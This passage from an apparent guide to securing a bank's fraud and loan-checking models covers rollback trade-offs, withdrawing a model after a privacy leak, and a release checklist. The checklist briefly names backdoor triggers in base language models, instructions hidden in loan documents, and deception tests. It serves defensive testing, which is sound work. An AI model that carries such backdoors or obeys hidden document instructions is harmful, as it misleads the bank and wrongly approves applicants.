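7. Test before release. Run the trusted holdout by category, the adversarial test and the membership test, then give the new model a small random share of payments.

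Step 4 involves a trade-off. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an automatic rollback in a field such as fraud can silently restore a model whose known faults prompted the retraining. Suppose the old model catches 72% of electronics fraud, compared with 65% for the current one, but 10 percentage points less travel fraud. Restoring it would save the bank $42,000 a month in electronics and lose $12,000 in travel, so the rollback makes sense if analysts watch travel more closely.

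For the final trial, the bank could send 20% of electronics payments to the new model for two weeks, then wait two more weeks for early disputes. It would expect about 17 disputes over missed frauds if recall is back to 80%, and about 29 if it is still 65%. The trial is large enough to detect a clear failure but not a small one.

### When a privacy leak requires withdrawing a model

Rolling back to the previous model rarely fixes a privacy leak, because that model was usually trained on data about many of the same people. The bank should withdraw a model from its users when an attack works with the access those users have and the result could harm someone. A language model that completes real customers' account numbers meets this test. So does a model trained on suspicious-activity reports if outsiders can query it to find out who is in the data.

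Restricting access may be enough to fix a milder leak. If an audit finds that exact scores reveal membership in the card model's data, the bank can give clients risk bands instead and repeat the attack to check whether the leak remains. Shutting down the card model would be drastic, because the model stops about $960,000 of fraud a month and membership mostly reveals that someone is a customer.

If someone has copied the model file, withdrawing the model doesn't remove their copy. The bank should treat the copy as it would a stolen customer file, unless its tests show that nobody could realistically extract personal data from it. Under the GDPR, a firm normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal-data breach to notify the regulator, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The bank has to train the replacement model without the exposed records or with stronger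 protection. It should keep one sealed copy of the old model for investigators, for as long as the law allows, and delete its other copies.

### Release and review checklist

The bank completes this list before each release and reviews it every three months, or sooner if it adds a data source. "Stop" means the owner blocks the release or, for a model already in use, starts the incident procedure. Someone other than the owner should check the evidence.

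| Threat | Evidence on file | Owner | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or altered feed | Same-day checks of units, missing values and number of flags | Head of data engineering | A feature the model needs fails its check |
| Drift | Weekly recall by category; control-group results; figures from the original release | Lead developer of the card model | Recall is below 75% two weeks running, or one category falls by more than 10 points without an explanation |
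| False labels | Blind second review of 200 closed cases a month; disputes by shop and linked account | Head of case operations | Reviewers disagree on more than six cases, or a suspect source is still in the training data |
| Insider backdoor | Label ledger; results with and without each data source; test with 50 changed labels | Head of security engineering | Nobody gets an alert within a day, or one source changes a category's result without an explanation |
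| Backdoor in a base model | File hashes; scan on arrival and after fine-tuning; tests with varied dates, names and topics | Lead developer of the loan-checking model | The file doesn't match its hash, or a trigger changes the answer |
| Adversarial inputs | Recall and money lost under random changes, analysts' tactics and a surrogate attack | Head of fraud strategy | Recall on altered frauds is more than 10 points below recall on the originals |
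| Instructions hidden in documents | Paired applications with hidden instructions and harmless text | Head of lending operations | Hidden instructions cause more wrong approvals than the limit set in advance |
| Membership inference | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, overall and for rare groups | Privacy officer | Any group exceeds its limit |
| Inversion and extraction | Attack results with and without the model; planted-record results | Privacy officer | The model completes a real customer's private details, or the gain for people in the training data exceeds its limit |
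| Changed behaviour in a language model | Case-by-case comparison after each update or prompt edit; refusal and deception tests | Lead developer of the loan-checking model | Significantly more answers get worse than better, or harmful answers exceed the limit |
| Failed recovery | A timed drill that restores the last verified model and its rules | Head of security engineering | The drill fails, or nobody can show which data the restored model was trained on |
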